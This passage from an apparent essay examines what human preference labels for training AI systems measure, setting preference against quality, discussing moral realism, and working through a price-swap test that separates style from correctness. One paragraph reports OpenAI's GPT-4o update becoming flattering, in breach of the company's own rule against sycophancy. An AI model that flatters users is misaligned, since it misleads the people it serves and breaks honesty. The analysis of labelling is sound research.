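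In one of their examples, developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The developers have learned what users would enjoy, but they would need to ask a different question to learn whether the chatbot should generate these stories, given the law and authors' rights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right about what many developers ask for. But it's less certain that annotators supply it, because Röttger and colleagues inferred that annotators given little guidance fall back on their own views.

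If the labels refer to a standard, "better" could mean several things. Only some of these meanings require moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks or decides.

| What makes a response better | Example | What would settle it | Does it require moral realism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is correct | $100 for the shirt | Arithmetic | No |
| It meets a specification | A sonnet with fourteen lines | The specification | No |
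| Competent judges would approve of it | A well-made poem | What those judges would say | Depends on what makes them competent |
| It is morally right | Advice about a friend who cheated | The moral facts | Yes |

People write specifications, but they can still be wrong about whether something meets one, just as a chess player can make an illegal move even though people invented the rules. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o broke the company's own rule against sycophancy, whether or not the rule is a good one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such standards should suit the system's role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate them. Until those people have negotiated a standard, there may be no correct answer for annotators to give. In that case, the annotators' choices help create the standard, a role Coyne calls authority.

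If quality is what competent judges would approve, the preference and quality readings are nearly the same. The standard is still a set of preferences, but those of people better informed than the annotators, so the annotators can be wrong about quality. If Maya would switch to "$100" after seeing the calculation, her own informed preferences are enough to make her first choice wrong.

Maya's case needs only arithmetic, but it's often harder to say which preferences need correcting. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that a preference ordering doesn't include anyone's reasons for holding it. Economists who exclude choices made under addiction, or who correct for biases, need something besides the ordering to tell them which choices are distorted. If a lonely user prefers a chatbot that flatters him, someone has to decide whether loneliness has distorted his judgment or he just wants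 flattery.

A developer can define competent judges as people who are attentive, well informed and consistent. These are psychological conditions, so the definition doesn't require moral realism. Defining competence as the ability to see what is truly right would require it.

Only a moral standard that holds independently of what people decide, or would decide, requires moral realism. A developer who rejects moral realism gives up only the version of the quality reading that relies on such a standard, and can still say that a response about the cheating friend meets the company's policy or that informed people would endorse it. A moral realist may think there is a right answer about the friend but doubt that annotators' choices have much to do with it.

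### Would different facts have led to different labels?

A fact can exist without being what the scores measure. The shirt's original price was $100, but this is behind the scores only if it affected what annotators chose. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that differences in a latent variable cause differences in the responses. They defend this for differences across a population and warn that a model of such differences doesn't show what happens in any one person's mind.

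A developer could test for this with the shirt question by swapping the prices. In the original pair, the friendly response gives the wrong price and wins 69 percent of the time. A new group could choose between the same friendly response with the price and calculation corrected to give $100, and a bare "$96". If the friendly response again won 69 percent of the time, the price would have made no difference to the labels. Suppose instead that it won 95 percent of the time, a score difference of 2.94. If the effects of style and correctness simply add up, then

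style − correctness = 0.80

style + correctness = 2.94

so style is worth 1.87 and correctness 1.07. These annotators did respond to the correct price, but the friendly style influenced them more. The developer could compare the two numbers with each other, though not directly with results from another group, whose unit might be different.

A similar test would be harder to interpret in the case of the friend who cheated. The developer could change the story so that the friend sold copies of the exam instead of glancing at a neighbor's paper. If more annotators then favored reporting the friend, the seriousness of the cheating would have affected their choices. A moral realist could say they had recognized a stronger duty to report it. But someone who thinks annotators only express their attitudes would predict the same result, because people also feel more strongly about more serious cheating.
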